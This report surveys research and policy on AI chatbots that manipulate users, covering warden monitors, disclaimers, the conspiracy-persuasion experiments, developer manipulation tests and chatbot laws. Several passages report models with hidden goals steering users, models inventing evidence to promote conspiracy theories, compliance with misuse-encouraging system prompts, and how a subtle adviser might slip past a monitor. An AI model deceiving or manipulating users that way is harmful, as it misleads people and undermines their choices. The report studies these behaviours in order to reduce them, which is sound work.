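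A warden doesn't need to be as capable as the AI it monitors. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations with LLMs in place of human users. Assistants with hidden goals succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one, and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. Recognising pressure or a one-sided comparison may take less expertise than giving the advice. But these assistants had to push for a particular choice within a short conversation, and a warden might not notice if an adviser only left out one good option.

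Users also have to trust the warden. Participants rated their trust in it 3.9 out of 5, although most weren't familiar with similar systems. They may have been relying on one AI to tell them whether to trust another. This is an improvement if the warden is accurate and has no stake in the decision, but a biased warden could steer people by selectively calling honest advice manipulative.

### Which measures improve discernment?

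| Measure | Evidence | Effect on discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer | No significant effect on trust or credibility in the sunscreen experiment; some benefit in Bo and colleagues | Improved on logic questions, not on estimates |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Less reliance on bad logic advice in Bo and colleagues | No clear improvement; may lower reliance in general |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | People judged answers more accurately in Steyvers and colleagues | Improved |
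| Warning that AI may manipulate | 48% less political persuasion in Orchinik and Rand | Untested on accurate advice; general trust barely changed |
| Briefing on manipulation tactics | Manipulative suggestions followed 60% of the time, not 72%, in Poonsiriwong and colleagues; not significant | Mixed for ordinary media; unknown for chatbots |
| Live alert that users can dismiss | 54%, not 72%, in Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Better choice of hotel; untested on good advice |
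| LLMimic tutorial | 42% lower odds of persuasion in Fan and colleagues | Mostly general resistance |
| Answering before the AI | Mixed results in research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Depends on what the user knows |
| Verification button | False health claims less credible to those who clicked in Liao and Sundar | Untested on true claims |
| Warden | Hidden goals succeeded 30% of the time, not 65%, in Wachowiak and colleagues | Improved, at a cost of 9 points for honest help |

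## What can developers and lawmakers do?

Warnings and checking tools work only if users notice and act on them. Developers can instead change the model so that it misleads fewer people, and lawmakers can require companies to test their models or disclose what their chatbots are for. Changes to the model are best supported by evidence, but a hostile deployer can undo some of them. Most of the laws require a chatbot to reveal that it is an AI, which matters less to users than whose interests it serves.

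### Telling a model to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). An LLM then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again. The LLM had permission to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

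The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through extra training. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively, raising belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowering it by 12.9 when it argued against one.

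In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points when arguing for it, 62% less than before, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against it. The instruction therefore weakened misleading persuasion far more than accurate persuasion. Few of the measures aimed at users have been shown to do this. The researchers call this experiment exploratory because they did not preregister it separately.

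In about 15% of conversations, the model did not promote the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14.4 points. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the 7.4-point improvement to such reversals, but their figures suggest a more even split. When the model did promote the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, or 64% as much as before. Weaker persuasion would then explain about 4.3 points of the improvement, and the reversals about 3. This estimate is rough because the model may have been more willing to promote theories that had some true evidence behind them.

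A model can also promote a false theory with true facts. For example, it might describe a real government cover-up from the 1960s without mentioning that the cover-up has nothing to do with the theory. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

Every model had instructions to argue as a confident expert, so the experiments can't show how much sounding like one added to its persuasiveness. But trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of how much participants changed their beliefs, whether the model was promoting the conspiracy theory or debunking it. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less. In the first experiment, participants also trusted AI more after the conversation, before they learned that it might have lied, and the increase was slightly larger when it had promoted a conspiracy theory. A developer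 therefore couldn't have told from users' trust ratings that the model was misleading them.

### Models that refuse

The fourth experiment compared four newer models with their developers' default safeguards. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each one to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
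|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%. A capable model can therefore resist an instruction to mislead, though the other three models show that this doesn't happen by default. Claude raised belief in the theory the most even though it made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini, so a model can be persuasive without lying constantly.

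Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. They wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. When a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When a model promoted it, that share rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

Corrections also worked well. Participants who had heard a model promote a theory were told it might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew what each participant had heard. Outside an experiment, victims might not receive a correction for months, if at all,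 because someone would first have to discover the deception.

### Who has to cooperate?

A deployer who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction to be accurate out of the system prompt. A refusal that comes from training is harder to avoid. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to lie, as a hostile deployer might, and it mostly didn't comply.

Refusals don't restrain the developer, who decides what to train the model to refuse, or anyone who can retrain the model. FAR.AI, a research organisation, removed the safeguards from GPT-4o for the first experiment, although OpenAI has not released that model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone can download an open-weight model, and retraining it doesn't require the developer's permission. A propagandist can also switch to another model if one refuses.

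Correcting a deception requires someone who knows about it and can reach the people affected. A chatbot company has the conversation logs, so it could contact users much as a carmaker recalls faulty cars. A company that misled its users on purpose would be unlikely to contact them.

### How developers test for manipulation

Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the threshold as exploratory, and the definition doesn't quantify "substantially".

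Google could still release a model that reached the threshold if it judged that safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable. In doing so, it may consider whether another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for one company, since holding back its own model might achieve little. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful company's safeguards would become the standard for the rest.

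For Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people either talked to a model instructed to persuade them or read cards with arguments. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that it was well short of the framework's threshold.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them, and the rest read cards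 that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to and in 8.8% when not. But the extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Developers who train a model to avoid these tactics might therefore make it more pleasant without making it much less persuasive.

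The researchers counted eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They did not count false claims of expertise or one-sided selections of facts. A model could get a good score and still mislead people by sounding knowledgeable and leaving out the other side.

xAI used a much simpler test. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), one model tries to get another to say a secret word within 15 turns, without saying the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games and Grok 4 won 13%, and xAI concluded that Grok 4.20's powers of persuasion posed no significant risk. Yet Grok 4 is the model that raised belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points, so a low score in this game says little about how well a model persuades people.

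More worryingly, the same document reports that when system prompts encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of tests, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. That ability makes a model more useful to both honest and dishonest deployers.

Other tests use an AI judge. *CogManip* (2026) scored 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2, scored clearly higher than the rest. More capable models tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4, one of the most capable, was not among the four most manipulative. This is further evidence that developers can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

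### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk in its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced these to three and dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would deal with persuasion through its guidelines for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to this change.

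Investigations can expose operations such as the fake Burke Institute, but they start after somebody has misused a model and don't measure how persuasive a new one is, so the critics had a point. But whether a company has a formal threshold is a poor guide to how its models behave. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even though OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, while Gemini 3 Pro mostly complied despite Google's threshold, which is for much more severe harm than a changed opinion about a conspiracy theory.

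### Does any test vary how expert the AI seems?

Neither Google's experiments nor xAI's game varied how expert the model seemed. Google's participants rated how knowledgeable the model was only after talking to it. They rated it lower on health than on finance or policy, and it was also least persuasive on health. Perceived competence might explain why it was less persuasive there, but participants also found the model more repetitive on health, and the cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive on that topic.

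To test whether a model's apparent competence makes it more persuasive, a developer could let a random half of the participants see it answer several questions correctly before it tries to mislead them. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI with a perfect record was much better at talking people out of correct answers when they knew about its record. Tests in which people use the model for the first time may therefore seriously underestimate how much a chatbot influences people who have relied on it for months.

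### What European law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, as well as the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only when the technique causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that most transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date. The dates below come from FEDIL's *AI Act update*, EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, and Massa, Grech and Scicluna.

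| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

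Article 5 seems best suited to blatant cases, such as a chatbot that deceives a vulnerable person into giving away their savings. It will be harder to apply to the kind of influence that the experiments measured. If a chatbot steers a million people towards a savings account that costs each of them €30 a year, they lose €30 million a year in total, but no individual suffers much. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might be able to count the losses together, but would still have to prove that the chatbot's technique caused them. The ban would be even harder to apply to a slanted answer about immigration, which may cause no measurable loss to anyone.

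Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The rule adds little for people who open ChatGPT, because they already know it is an AI. It is more useful against bots that pose as people, though experiments on AI labels have had mixed results. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, concludes that labels may improve transparency but that lawmakers need other safeguards too.

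The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the problem more directly. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI committed to assessing these risks when it signed the code in 2025, shortly after removing manipulation from its own framework. But the code doesn't prescribe a particular test, and regulators would learn much less from a word game between two models than from an experiment with people.

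### Chatbot laws in the United States

According to Stanford HAI, two federal bills introduced in 2023 that would have required AI labels did not pass. Several states have passed their own laws on chatbots. In 2018, California banned the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. Since January 2026, the state's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human.

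These laws have the same weakness as Article 50. They require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, but the experiments suggest that people respond more to being told about its bias or its intent to persuade. ChatGPT became less persuasive when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that it was politically biased, even though everyone already knew it was an AI. Disclosing an AI's intent to persuade had a similar effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

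A 2025 Utah law addresses this problem more directly, but it covers only mental health chatbots. If one of them promotes a product during a conversation, it must label the promotion as an advertisement and disclose any business relationship behind it. The same rule could apply to a chatbot that recommends a savings account or a hotel. Political slant would be harder to cover, because there may be no payment to disclose.

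### Limits on claims of expertise

Another California law, AB 489, which also took effect in January 2026, stops AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. The law is easy to justify, since a false claim to a licence misleads patients about something they rely on. But it may not reduce AI's influence much, since chatbots seem competent mainly because their answers are fluent, detailed and often right. Participants in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues thought an "AI nurse" was no more competent than ChatGPT.

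Lawmakers could require evidence for claims about accuracy. A company that advertised its chatbot as a tax expert would have to publish how often the chatbot answered tax questions correctly in tests designed by someone outside the company. This could help people trust a chatbot on one subject without assuming it was equally good at another. Nobody has yet tested whether users would read such figures or change their behaviour because of them.

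Developers could also make a chatbot's wording match its confidence, which helped people judge answers more accurately in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. This only works if the developer is honest, because a dishonest one could make the chatbot sound unsure about inconvenient facts.

### Publishing a chatbot's instructions

If companies had to publish their system prompts, journalists and researchers could look for political instructions and notice when they changed. This might have exposed the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 before people noticed its effects in Grok's replies. Publishing the prompts would take little effort, although companies might object that rivals could copy them.

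But a published prompt reveals only part of what a company controls. A slant can also come from training or from the choice of websites that the chatbot searches. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that the published prompt was the one in use. Few users would read the prompt, so publishing it would have to work mainly by making companies afraid of bad publicity.

### Outside audits

Auditors examine a chatbot's answers, so they can detect a slant whatever its cause. They can ask matching questions about two rival parties and count how often the chatbot mentions each party's scandals, without having to decide what a perfectly neutral answer would be. If it mentions them in 50% of answers about one party and 40% about the other, auditors would need roughly 400 answers about each party to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An ordinary user who asked a few questions would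 have almost no chance. The scandals also have to be comparable, or an accurate chatbot could look biased.

Regular audits would make subtle slanting less profitable. In the earlier example of a slant worth $10 million, slanting stops paying once the chance of exposure is above 1%. Audits might well raise the chance above that level for a slant that every user sees, but they would be less likely to catch one that depends on what the chatbot remembers about each user. To find that kind, auditors would need test accounts with long and varied histories, or access to real conversations with the users' identities removed.

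Someone also has to choose the auditors and decide what counts as slanted or false. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness, warns that a political faction could capture the body that judges truth and use it for propaganda or censorship. It recommends rules against egregious untruths, which would leave room for reasonable disagreement. Such rules would catch invented evidence but miss a misleading selection of true facts. Several competing auditors could look for both and publish their questions and the chatbot's answers, so that readers could check their judgments.

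*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford HAI brief from August 2026, proposes a legal duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of AI agents. Lawyers and financial advisers often have a similar duty to put their clients' interests first, because clients can't easily check their advice. The duty would cover a recommendation that served the company instead of the user, even if every sentence in it was accurate, and courts wouldn't have to decide which political view was correct. Users could still struggle to prove a breach without seeing the company's instructions and records, so the duty would work better with audits.
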